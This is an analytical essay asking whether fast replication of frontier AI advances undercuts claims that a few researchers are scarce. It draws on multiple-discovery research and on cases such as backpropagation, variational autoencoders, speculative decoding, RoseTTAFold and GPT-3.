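# How fast frontier AI breakthroughs are replicated, and what that says about the scarcity of key researchers

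## What the argument claims and what it would take to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A frontier laboratory is a developer whose best model is at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. When one laboratory shows that a new method works, others often have something similar soon afterward. Some people think that at most a few hundred researchers set the pace of AI progress. Critics point to this pattern and argue that if rivals can catch up so quickly, the researchers who got there first cannot have been so special.

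A breakthrough can be a new method for any of several stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it can predict each next piece of a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, to bring out a particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the parameters shift to make rewarded behaviour more likely. All these stages take compute, the computing power used for training, experiments and running the finished model. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

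### The scarcity claim

Key-person scarcity is the claim that frontier progress is limited by its dependence on a few researchers who are hard to replace. The claim appears mostly in interviews and in reporting about pay, so the wording is loose and the numbers vary a lot.

One of the smaller estimates comes from *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary in which a venture capitalist recalls an AI technologist saying that "maybe 100 people" anywhere knew how to build a model as good as the best of the day. The article doesn't name the technologist or give a method for the estimate. The investor grants that the number has grown as AI research became more popular and open-source models spread, but adds that very few people can extend the frontier of what a model can do. That is a different skill, since someone may know how to build a model as good as last year's best and have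 no idea what comes next. Most cases of replication are evidence only of the ability to match existing models.

Other estimates are higher. Eight sources gave Reuters figures from a few dozen people to around a thousand, in a report that the Gulf Times carried. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide had the right qualifications. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explained the reasoning behind such counts in August 2025, when a CNBC interviewer asked him what such a small group could know that others do not. According to Fortune (2025), he described it as a bet and a hope that the industry still needs "a handful of algorithmic ideas" to reach superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can work them out.

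Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made versions of this claim with different numbers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes him saying that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers". In a June 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Biohub* (2026), he gave a lower number, saying that progress in AI does not take hundreds or thousands of researchers and that a very strong group of "a dozen or a couple dozen people" can manage it. The hosts had asked how Biohub, the nonprofit biology institute he co-founded, recruits against commercial laboratories. His answer was about how large a team needs to be, which does not imply that only two dozen such people exist. Twenty-four people could be a sufficient team even if the world had ten thousand capable researchers. The advice he later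 recalled getting from Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, does not imply that such people are scarce either. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang told him that "you don't need a lot of people" and that what counts is the density of talent.

Commentators often take the claim for granted. When researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026, Kahn (2026) saw the departures as a reason to question whether Google's parent company could stay at the forefront, in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*.

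The pay offers of 2025 are better evidence than any of these remarks that employers believe some version of the argument. Meta offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*, though offers in the tens of millions were more typical. Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Meta disputes the general picture. In *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a Meta spokesman complains that others had "misrepresented" the packages, and Meta's technology chief says that only a small number of leadership roles command a premium.

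Even at face value, the offers do not show that any one recruit was the only person who could do the job. A package of $1.5 billion over six years comes to $250 million a year, about a third of one percent of the $72.2 billion that, by Witman's figures, Meta put into capital spending in 2025. A researcher who made that spending half a percent more productive would be worth the money. Zuckerberg made much the same point to The Information, calling the pay of top researchers "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. Still, the offers do suggest that employers believe such researchers are scarce, because no company pays such sums if hundreds of equally good people would come for less.

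### The argument from replication

Replication, in this dispute, means that a second group obtains a method or capability that a first group has already shown, by whatever route. Written out in steps, the argument against key-person scarcity goes like this:

1. When one laboratory shows a major new method or capability, other laboratories usually match it soon afterwards.
2. They do so without the people who made the original advance.
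3. If others can match an advance soon, and without its originators, then the advance would have come soon even if the originators had never worked on it.
4. If most major advances would have come soon without their originators, then no small group of irreplaceable researchers limits frontier progress.
5. Therefore key-person scarcity is false.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that one can check case by case. Most of the difficulty is in steps 3 and 4.

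Step 4 treats two claims as one. The first, individual indispensability, is that an advance would have come much later without a particular person or team. The second, pool scarcity, is that few people can do frontier work, even if any of them could replace any other. For example, a country with only forty heart surgeons has too few, even if it could manage without any one of them.

If Anthropic matched an OpenAI result in four months, without help from anyone who worked on the original, that would be evidence against the claim that OpenAI's team was indispensable. It would not weaken the case for pool scarcity, because Anthropic's researchers come from the same few hundred people. Evidence against pool scarcity has to come from a group whose members have not worked at a frontier laboratory and would not have been on anyone's list of the top thousand researchers. If such a group matched the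 result, that would be evidence against both claims.

This matters because the people quoted above mostly assert pool scarcity. Altman's medium-sized handful is a group any member of which might find the next idea, and Zuckerberg talks about a small number of researchers whom every laboratory wants. Many examples of the leading laboratories matching one another, however quickly, would not refute either claim.

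Real outsiders are hard to find, because a new company may be founded or staffed by people from an established lab. Axios describes Thinking Machines Lab, where Tulloch worked, as full of exiles from OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Failure by outsiders is also hard to interpret, because they tend to be short of compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If MiniMax falls behind, it is hard to tell from outside whether the cause is a lack of talent or a lack of chips.

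A case from biology comes closer to a proper test. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics got most of the way to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. This is some evidence against pool scarcity. But how close the team came is debatable, and the people who can do this kind of work on proteins may be a small pool themselves.

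### What a replication lag measures

The replication lag is the time from the first group's result to the second group's matching result. According to step 3 of the argument, a short lag is a sign that the advance was coming anyway, but the lag alone is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

Let L be the time between the first group's success and the quickest rival's matching it, and let D be how much later someone else would have succeeded if the first group had not existed. The argument holds only if D is short, but we can observe only L. Whatever the rival learned from the first group, whether from a paper, a rumour or the bare fact that the thing can be done, probably saved it time and is unlikely to have slowed it down. D is therefore normally at least as long as L, but L doesn't tell us how much longer D could be. If the lag was four months, the rivals might have been four months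 from the answer when the first group succeeded, but the lag would fit equally well if they would have needed six years on their own.

The saving can be large even when the first group keeps its method secret, because a public demonstration that something works (an existence proof) shows others where to look. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible directions to explore, only one of which works, and needs three months to test each. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will take 16.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a rival's demonstration reveals the right direction, it will take three months. A laboratory with enough compute and staff to test all ten at once needs three months in either case, so existence proofs should save the most time for laboratories that can run the fewest experiments at once.

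The lag gives the delay D more or less directly only in cases of independent discovery, where the second group reaches the result without having learned of the first group's. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and they are far more useful to the argument than cases of ordinary catching up.

If rivals wanted a result and had the compute for it, a long lag before they replicated it supports the claim that particular researchers were indispensable, because the rivals would have taken at least as long without the first group's work. When the lag is short, we can't conclude much until we know what the second group had learned from the first.

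The lower bound can fail in unusual circumstances. The first group may slow others down by hiring the people who would have found the result elsewhere, or a rival may drop a half-finished project because it can buy access to the first group's product. It is also somewhat unclear what it means to imagine that a laboratory never existed, since its researchers would presumably have worked elsewhere and might have made the same discovery there.

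A test must also choose which dates to compare. Outsiders mostly see release dates, but the work may have succeeded many months earlier. In an invented example, laboratory A gets a method working in January and in September releases a model that uses it. Laboratory B learns of the method from that release, has it working in October and releases its own model in November. Laboratory C gets the same method working in April without having heard of A's work, but finds it too expensive to sell and doesn't release a model until July of the next year.

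| Laboratory | Method works internally | Public release | Lag behind A by release dates | Lag behind A by internal dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | September | – | – |
| B | October | November | 2 months | 9 months |
| C | April | July of the next year | 10 months | 3 months |

B looks like the faster follower by release date, but C was faster by internal date. C is also the only independent discoverer of the three, so only its timing shows that the method would have existed three months later without A. An observer with only release dates would probably mistake C for a late imitator. B's nine-month lag includes eight months when it didn't know there was anything to copy, and the copying itself took one month. If C had got the method running a month before A did, C would be the originator, but the public record would still credit A.

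### Four explanations of a short lag

If the lag is short, whichever dates are used to measure it, it could have at least four explanations, with quite different implications for the scarcity claims.

Perhaps ideas are abundant and compute is scarce, so that many researchers already suspect what will work and the first to show it is whoever has the compute to run the experiments. Epoch AI offers some support for this, since most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and several of the biggest innovations of recent years came from OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute. But Epoch AI also points out that rich companies can probably hire the best people, so talent could also explain those innovations. If the compute explanation is right, laboratories should catch up roughly in order of how much compute they have, regardless of who works for them. They should need about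 as much compute as the leader used, minus whatever better chips and software have saved since. Some should match the breakthrough before the leader has disclosed anything about it. These results would be strong evidence against both scarcity claims.

A rich laboratory that lags is hard to explain on this view. Witman writes that Meta's Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception in April 2025, in a year of enormous capital spending, and that Zuckerberg responded by looking for new people.

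The second possibility is that rivals stop exploring and start building once the leader publishes its method or shows that the result is possible. Epoch AI calls the latter a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too, and they put great effort into it. In that case nobody should match the result before its disclosure, and the lag should be shorter for methods with a detailed paper than for secret ones. Any competent group with enough compute could catch up, including academics and newcomers. It could skip the experiments that led the leader to dead ends, but it would still need its own training run. In Epoch AI's example, that run might take three months even for a laboratory that understood everything on the day of release. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for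 final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to experiment. A short lag of this kind shows that many people can reproduce a breakthrough, but particular researchers could still be indispensable for making it first.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is a cheaper way to catch up. Anyone who can query the stronger model, or download it if it is open-weight, can do this without understanding how it was made. Because distillation requires access, a laboratory that announces a result but keeps the model private should hold its lead for longer. Distillation should also take much less compute than the leader used. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it describes as patchy, that the savings are several-fold for broad capabilities and larger for narrow ones. The copy should do better on popular benchmarks, the standard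 tests used to compare models, than on tasks its developer did not target, so the measured lag will depend on the test. A match achieved this way is very weak evidence about scarcity in either form, because the developer gains the capability without gaining the skill that produced it.

Researchers take their skills with them when they change employers. Much of what a frontier researcher knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned by doing the work or working beside those who do it. If hiring drives fast replication, the laboratories that hired from the leader should catch up first, some months after the new staff arrive, whether or not anyone has published. A laboratory with the same papers and compute but no such recruits should stay behind. The cost of catching up would include very high pay as well as compute. Step 2 of the argument would then fail, because the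 rival had help from the originators or their colleagues. A short lag would even support pool scarcity, since only a few people would have the know-how and it would spread only as fast as they changed employers.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a single case may fit more than one. Epoch AI reports that several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), and that some used several times less training compute. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals only needed as much compute as OpenAI had used. It fits a published hint, a distilled model or a recruit with inside knowledge about equally well, and choosing among these requires knowing what each follower had access to and from what date.

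## Simultaneous discovery in science and in machine learning

Independent discoveries are the best evidence of how much later an advance would have come without the people credited with it. Sociologists began collecting examples about a century ago, and machine learning has since produced several good ones.

### The classic lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, puts the list at "some 150 cases". For example, four astronomers, including Galileo, observed sunspots in 1611. Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774, and Bell and Gray both invented the telephone in 1876. Five people arrived at the conservation of energy between 1843 and 1847.

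Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions come when the culture is ready for them. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will build a steamboat.

Some of their entries are much weaker evidence than others. The thermometer has eight claimants, whose followers never settled who had copied whom. For one result in geometry, the list pairs Saccheri in 1733 with Lobachevsky in 1840. A gap of 107 years suggests that somebody would have found the result eventually, but it counts against the claim that a replacement would have turned up soon.

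Merton, who taught at Columbia University, contrasted these multiples with singletons, discoveries made only once. In his 1961 article *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* he worked with 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and another 17 had five or more. The largest collection so far is the psychologist Dean Simonton's, with 1,434 multiples. It took a decade of searching by hand, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

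### Merton's two claims

Merton thought that multiples were the normal case and singletons the exception, the reverse of how most people would see them. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton usually occurs because one scientist publishes first, and the others who were working towards the same result hear about it and move on to something else. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton's evidence included how much scientists worry about being first, since they would have little reason to worry if nobody else were close.

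This claim is hard to test because a defender can describe any singleton as a multiple that somebody cut short. Merton seems to have seen the problem, since *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

Discoveries that stayed secret avoid the difficulty, because nobody could copy them or give up the search on learning that someone else had won. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left much of his work on electricity in his notebooks, and other people later made the same discoveries without seeing it, an example *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes from Merton. Cavendish had tested the inverse-square law of electrical force by about 1773, and Coulomb published it in 1785. He had also found the relation we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Ohm published it in 1827. Merton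 was right that a second discoverer came, but it took about 12 years in one case and 46 in the other.

Merton attached conditions to the word "inevitable". He pointed out that we know who made each discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes, or how good they must be, to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if a funding agency cut the number of groups on a hard problem to one or two to avoid duplication, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". He also argued that duplicate discoveries are useful, because other scientists can miss a published finding, and a second or third announcement gives them another chance to notice it.

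Merton also argued that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, which makes a genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". This was his answer to a common argument at the time, that if lesser scientists keep duplicating the discoveries of great ones, the great ones are superfluous. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that the subtitle of Merton's November 1961 *New Scientist* article contains both this argument and the promise of "a broader view".

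His best-known example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton went through about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 multiples, which involved 30 other scientists. None of the 30 duplicated all of those discoveries alone, but they included Helmholtz, Rayleigh and Cavendish, so it took some very eminent scientists to duplicate his work.

Applied to AI, Merton's position would be that almost no result depends on one researcher, but a few researchers may still account for much of the speed of progress. Critics of the idea that key researchers are scarce usually cite only the first claim.

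### How common multiples are

We can't estimate how common simultaneous discoveries are from lists of famous ones, because nobody who compiled such a list also counted the discoveries that were made once. Fame also skews the lists, because historians have searched the records on calculus and natural selection for rival claims, and nobody does this for an ordinary paper. To get a rate, someone has to start with a whole population of ideas and count how many have two discoverers.

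The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to answer this question. In the oldest, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966 whether others had beaten them to a result. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers. The rate per project is much lower, since careers contain many projects. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests about 2.5% per project if the respondents were halfway through on average.

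Hill and Stein got a similar number from much better data. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared databank before publication, and the databank keeps them confidential. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on the same protein without knowing about each other. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened with 2.9% of proteins.

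Painter and colleagues looked at new technical words in evolutionary medicine. Of the 3,488 words that entered the field and stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is closer to the truth, because the count includes words that the same author used in two papers.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office had to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a ratio of 0.02%.

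Clancy then uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would be delayed if its first discoverer dropped out. Suppose the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is a constant 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), so most ideas would still be unpublished. If a project takes two years rather than one, the range rises to 74–82%.

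The constant rate is a big assumption. As a field fills in around a missing result, the result may become more obvious, or researchers may move on and never return to it. Periods when politics cut off communication for years provide a partial check. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, as described by Clancy, found that the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% in the First World War. The topics of the two sides' papers also drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If the same discoveries had been coming anyway, the two sides should have kept working on the same things.

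Soviet and American mathematicians worked apart for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Iron Curtain came down, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, which America's large and very good pool of mathematicians had not explored.

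All these figures lump important ideas together with minor ones. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas we know will be big, but not for the rest. That makes sense, because more people work on a problem when they can see that solving it would matter. This finding is the most relevant evidence for frontier AI, where several well-funded laboratories are usually pursuing the same few goals. A rate for average proteins probably understates how often these laboratories would make the same discovery independently.

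Li and colleagues tried to study breakthroughs directly, with citation data. They use the disruption index, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper. Let N_i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the older work, then D is 60/200, or 0.3. A high value suggests that the new paper has replaced what it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2 from a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They then looked for groups of papers that had displaced the same predecessor, which they count as multiples. For example, Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 both reworked Gödel's results of 1931. They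 conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and that Merton was right about inevitability.

The method can't really support such a strong conclusion. Two papers may replace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery, and one team may have read the other's paper. Another of their examples is the 1953 discovery of the double helix, which they credit independently to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data.

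*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) notes that the index can also hide real simultaneous discoveries. If one of the two papers cites the other, as often happens when a journal prints them together, every later paper that cites both counts against the one that cited the other. So the study probably misses some true multiples and includes some false ones. It is decent evidence that important papers tend to have closely related counterparts, but it does not measure the rate of independent discovery.

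### What multiples imply about individuals

A simple probability model shows how far one can get from multiples to claims about people. Suppose that many researchers are looking for an idea, that each has a small chance of finding it in some period, and that none of them hears about the others' success. The number of times the idea is found then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If m is the expected number of discoveries, the probability of exactly k discoveries is

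P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

If m = 1, each idea is discovered once on average. The chance that nobody finds a given idea is e^(−1), or 36.8%. The chance of exactly one discovery is also 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. So 63.2% of ideas are found, and about 42% of those (26.4 out of 63.2) are multiples, even though all the discoverers work by luck and more than a third of the ideas go unfound.

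Now remove somebody. In one version of this world, ten groups contribute equally to the total of m = 1. In another, a single group contributes half of it and the rest share the other half. The share of multiples is 42% in both, because the formula depends only on the total. But losing a group has very different consequences:

| Who is at work | Expected discoveries (m) | Chance that somebody finds the idea | Average wait, if m is a yearly rate |
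|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.0 | 63% | 12 months |
| Everyone except one of ten equal groups | 0.9 | 59% | 13 months |
| Everyone except the group with half the total rate | 0.5 | 39% | 24 months |

An observer who knew only that 42% of discoveries were multiples could not tell whether losing the best group would delay progress by one month or twelve. This puts numbers on Merton's point about genius. Others would also find 39% of the dominant group's ideas, so it would have many multiples, yet progress would take twice as long without it. Multiples show that a field has some redundancy, but not that all groups matter equally.

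A more useful statistic would be how often others duplicate one group's work. In this example, it is 59% for each of the ten equal groups and 39% for the dominant group. Nobody has collected these figures for AI laboratories, and doing so would be difficult because laboratories read each other's papers and drop projects when another laboratory finishes first.

The same formula can also be used to estimate m from the share of discoveries that are multiples. If that share is 2.9%, as with Hill and Stein's proteins, then m is only about 0.06, and researchers find fewer than 6% of the available ideas in the relevant period. In such a field, a good researcher who disappears leaves a real gap, because the others are working on other ideas.

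A single value of m does not fit all ideas, though. In Merton's 264 cases, the ratio of triples to pairs implies an m of about 0.85. With that m, the model predicts about two cases with five or more discoverers, but Merton had 17. Li and colleagues report the same long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's, in the protein data and in their own. This is probably because some ideas are far riper than others, although the way compilers group similar inventions may contribute. Many researchers pursue the ripe ideas, so almost any one of them is replaceable there. A field can have many such ideas and still depend on a few people for the rest.

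### Backpropagation

Backpropagation makes it practical to train neural networks, and nearly every system in this history relies on it. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, and most of its parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Improving the network requires knowing how much its error would change if each weight changed slightly. The obvious way to find out is to change the weights one at a time and rerun the network after each change, which would take a million runs for a single small improvement to a network with a million weights.

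Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight, using one run forwards through the network and one backwards. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 2 after the first step and 6 after the second. If the right answer was 5, the squared error is 1, and it changes at a rate of 2 for each unit of change in the output. Multiplying that rate by the second step's input, 2, gives a rate of 4 for the second weight. Multiplying it instead by the second weight, 3, and then by the original input, 1, gives a rate of 6 for the first weight. Working backwards lets each step reuse the result from the step after it, so adding weights doesn't require more runs.

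Several people found backpropagation, for different purposes. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in a 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long computation, not neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis to fit forecasting models in the social sciences, and published an application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker filed an invention report at Stanford in 1982 and published a technical report at MIT in 1985. Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, presented a closely related procedure at a French conference that year.

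David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed the version that made the method famous and circulated a technical report on it in September 1985. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* followed in *Nature* in October 1986 and mentions that Parker and LeCun had independently discovered variants of the procedure.

Going by publication dates, backpropagation itself would have arrived no later without Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, since Parker and LeCun had written it up in 1985 and Werbos and Linnainmaa long before. At least four or five people discovered it independently, which is strong evidence that no one of them was indispensable to its invention. Hinton accepts this. In Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he says that many people invented versions of it before Rumelhart, and that he himself gets too much credit for it.

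The case for the individuals rests on what happened between 1970 and 1986. For over a decade, anyone who read the right thesis could have trained a multilayer network, but almost nobody did. This was partly because computers were slow, and partly because few researchers in the 1970s cared about neural networks, so there weren't the many interested investigators that Merton thought necessary. Besides stating the algorithm, the *Nature* paper showed that the inner layers of a network learn useful features on their own, and after that people took notice. Persuading a field to use a method may be a scarcer skill than inventing it, and lists of multiples don't measure that skill.

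### Variational autoencoders

In the next case, the discoveries came much closer together. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the photograph from the list. A variational autoencoder instead turns the input into a range of likely values for each number, and draws one at random from each range before rebuilding. After training, the part that rebuilds photographs can turn random numbers into new faces.

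The random draw is a problem for backpropagation, because one can't ask how the output of a dice roll would have changed if a weight had been a little larger. The solution is now known as the reparameterization trick. The network produces an average μ and a spread σ, a separate source supplies a random number ε, and the network computes

z = μ + σε.

The randomness is now an outside input, and z is an ordinary function of μ and σ. If μ rises by 0.1, z does too, and backpropagation works as usual.

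Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. On 16 January 2014, 27 days later, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, which used the same method of getting gradients and much the same kind of model. Kingma and Welling acknowledge in the later version of their paper that the DeepMind group worked independently. This is easy to believe, since 27 days over Christmas is very little time to derive the theory, run the experiments and write a paper. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla used the same method for a different kind of model in a mid-2014 conference paper.

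These are dates of public posting, and either group might have had its result months earlier. Even so, the absence of Kingma and Welling probably wouldn't have delayed the field by more than a few weeks. Statisticians had long used the underlying approximation, and Hinton and others had trained networks with a similar two-part structure in the 1990s. By 2013, faster hardware and renewed interest in neural networks had made combining these ideas attractive.

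This case is not evidence against pool scarcity. All five principal authors specialized in a small corner of machine learning, and three of them already worked at DeepMind. Two years later, Kingma joined the founding staff of OpenAI. All five are the sort of people recruiters would have put on a list of the top few hundred researchers.

### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This is slow for a large model, which has to run through all its parameters for each token. But checking several proposed tokens takes hardly longer than producing one, because the model can process them in parallel. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the good ones.

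The difficulty is doing this without changing the large model's output. Suppose the large model would produce "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, while the small one drafts "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. Because the small model drafts "cat" too often, the procedure accepts "cat" with a probability of 60/80, or three quarters. It always accepts "dog", which the small model drafts too rarely. Overall, it accepts "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects a "cat" and chooses again from the words the small model drafts too rarely. Here "dog" is the only such word, so its share rises to 40%, and the final proportions exactly match the large model's.

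Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google Research posted this method on 30 November 2022, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and reported that it made an existing Google model two to three times faster. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* on 2 February 2023, with the same acceptance rule and a reported speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Google Research and DeepMind both belonged to Alphabet but were separate organisations until they merged in April 2023.

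The independence is less certain here than with variational autoencoders. Nine weeks is long enough for a capable team to read a paper and try the idea, and colleagues under one parent company talk to each other. But Leviathan and his co-authors call the DeepMind work an independent implementation in the later version of their paper. Both teams also built on the same earlier work, a scheme for drafting and checking several tokens at once that Mitchell Stern, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit had developed at Google and published in 2018. By late 2022 the companies with the largest models faced large bills for running them, which gave their researchers a reason to work on the same problem.

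So this is probably a multiple, which suggests that no single member of the Google Research team was indispensable. But both teams worked inside one of the richest AI companies in the world, so the case is very little evidence of what outsiders could have done. Position interpolation, a 2023 method for extending how much text a model can read, is a better candidate for that, and it belongs with the history of long context windows.

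### RoseTTAFold

The academic near-copy of AlphaFold 2 is a replication, not an independent discovery, but we know unusually well what the second group had learned from the first. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years they hold a blind test called CASP, in which groups submit predictions for proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public. At the end of November 2020 the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had won. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. These figures come from the full account of the system, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, by John Jumper and colleagues, which *Nature* did not publish until 15 July 2021.

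In the meantime other scientists had only a conference talk and a short summary to go on. A group around Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington built its own system, RoseTTAFold, from these hints. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (2021), Baek and colleagues list what they had picked up from DeepMind's presentation:

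- The network started from the raw alignments of related protein sequences, and not from statistics that someone had computed from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets any part of the input influence any other, in place of an older design that mostly linked neighbours.
- Information passed back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances between amino acids.
- A further component adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
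- All the parts trained together, from the sequence to the final shape.

That is much more than just knowing that it could be done. It is close to an outline of the design, though it leaves out nearly all the details that determine whether such a design works.

Baek and colleagues posted their RoseTTAFold preprint in mid-June 2021, about six and a half months after the CASP announcement and a month before DeepMind's paper. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (2023), by Zeming Lin and colleagues at Meta, reports a later test of both on recently solved proteins. AlphaFold 2 averaged about 0.88 and RoseTTAFold about 0.82 on the TM-score, a common measure of accuracy on which 1 is a perfect match.

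RoseTTAFold also needed less hardware. The Washington group trained it for about four weeks on eight graphics processors, while DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips. At the chips' rated peak speed, RoseTTAFold's training comes to roughly 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third of AlphaFold 2's 7.5 × 10^21. Real chips run well below their peak, so the true ratio could be quite different, and neither figure includes the experiments that came before the final run. Baek and colleagues did not have enough memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces of them.

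Baker's group had entered the 2020 CASP test and come second, far behind DeepMind. Half a year later, much the same people in the same laboratory had closed most of the gap. Their talent cannot have changed much, and they had no large increase in compute, but they now knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how. This is good evidence that a demonstration with a few hints can save years of work. It also means we can infer almost nothing from the delay of six and a half months about how long the field would have waited if DeepMind had never tried.

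The case is a weaker test of pool scarcity than "a small team of academics" suggests. Baker's group didn't need anyone from the AlphaFold team to catch up, but it was probably the best-qualified group in the world to do it. Baker had spent more than two decades on protein structure, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

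## GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The attempts to match GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, are probably the most closely studied case of replication in AI. Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, investigated them in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022).

Rivals took between seven months and two years to match GPT-3, depending on what counts as a match. Since early 2024, the median leader on one composite performance index has kept its place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-3 is an old case, but laboratories still described their methods in detail in 2020, so we know far more about what its followers learned from it than we do for most later models.

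### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, but it had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If someone typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model would usually continue with the French translation.

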